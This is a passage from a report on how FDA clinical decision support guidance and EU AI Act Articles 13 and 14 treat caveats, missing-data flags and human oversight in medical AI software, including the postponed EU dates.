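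The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria in federal law that such software must meet to avoid regulation as a device. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as a radiologist's written report, and it must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

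Caveats fall under that last criterion. The FDA recommends that the output show what is known and unknown about the patient, including "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". Its examples include a program that suggests treatments for kidney failure and indicates whether expected information is missing from the record, and another that tracks how far a patient with lung disease walks each day and flags days with no step count. The FDA also warns against information overload and suggests putting the information most relevant to the decision first, which is easier with an outside rule than with free text or a long form.

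The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and validated their software. The explanation should include the results of clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge how well the software might work for their own patients, and mention groups in which performance is untested or varies widely. It should also state which inputs the software needs and of what quality.

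Independent review takes time, so the FDA does not regard software for urgent decisions as meeting the fourth criterion. For example, a program that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is a device. A range rule for chest pain or suspected sepsis in an emergency department might well be a device too, even if its questions are good. The staging assistant in the invented case is closer to a tool that summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis for a clinician to revise. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules on that kind of tool, as long as the tool does not analyse the scan itself.

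The guidance does not call for evidence that caveats are accurate. The validation studies it describes concern the software's recommendations, and it sets no measure of whether a missing-data notice is true or marks the outputs that are wrong. A developer could follow every suggestion with a model whose missing-data flags are often false, although such flags would hardly help a clinician review the output. The guidance is also not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways. Software that counts as a device faces further requirements, which this guidance does not cover.

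### The European Union: transparency and human oversight

The EU's AI Act imposes its most demanding requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices that use AI. Two of its articles are relevant to caveats.

Article 13, on transparency, covers the instructions that a developer gives to the hospital. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, updated to July 2026, the instructions must state the level of accuracy that the developer has tested and that users can expect, and describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Incomplete reports would seem to be one such circumstance. Where appropriate, the instructions must specify what input data the system needs. They must also list any changes that the developer planned when the system was first assessed, so a hospital would know when to repeat its tests.

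These duties are more general than the American recommendation. Article 13 requires the developer to explain in general how the system handles its inputs, but it does not require the output for a particular patient to show which items were missing.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires the developer to enable the people in charge of a system to understand its limits and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article gives clinicians the means to review an output but does not oblige them to review each one. It requires a second check, by two people, only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features.

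Neither article mentions caveats or requires evidence that they are accurate. A developer that published the accuracy of its cancer stages and nothing about its caveats would apparently comply. But Article 13 requires the instructions to be correct, so if the developer used them to tell clinicians to treat a caveat as a sign of a doubtful stage, a regulator could reasonably ask for data to support that advice. No court or authority can settle this yet because the articles do not yet apply.

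#### Postponed dates and a pending change

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use in areas the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because product-safety law covers them. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* puts most medical devices with AI in the second group.

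Systems already on the market before the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A new prompt, or a new model behind the same interface, could greatly affect a system's caveats, but it is unclear whether either would count as a significant design change.

The articles may never apply directly to most medical devices. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into the laws for each kind of product, but the member states preferred to keep the two sets of rules side by side. The member states prevailed, according to the *AI Digital Health Newsletter* of MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association. A separate proposal to revise the medical device regulations has now reopened the question. It would apply the high-risk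 requirements to medical devices only if the European Commission adopted a further act, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the Parliament would vote on the revision in December.

A hospital that wants to know a product's flag precision and flag sensitivity before then can require the vendor, as a condition of purchase, to disclose those figures and to let the hospital rerun its own test records after every update.
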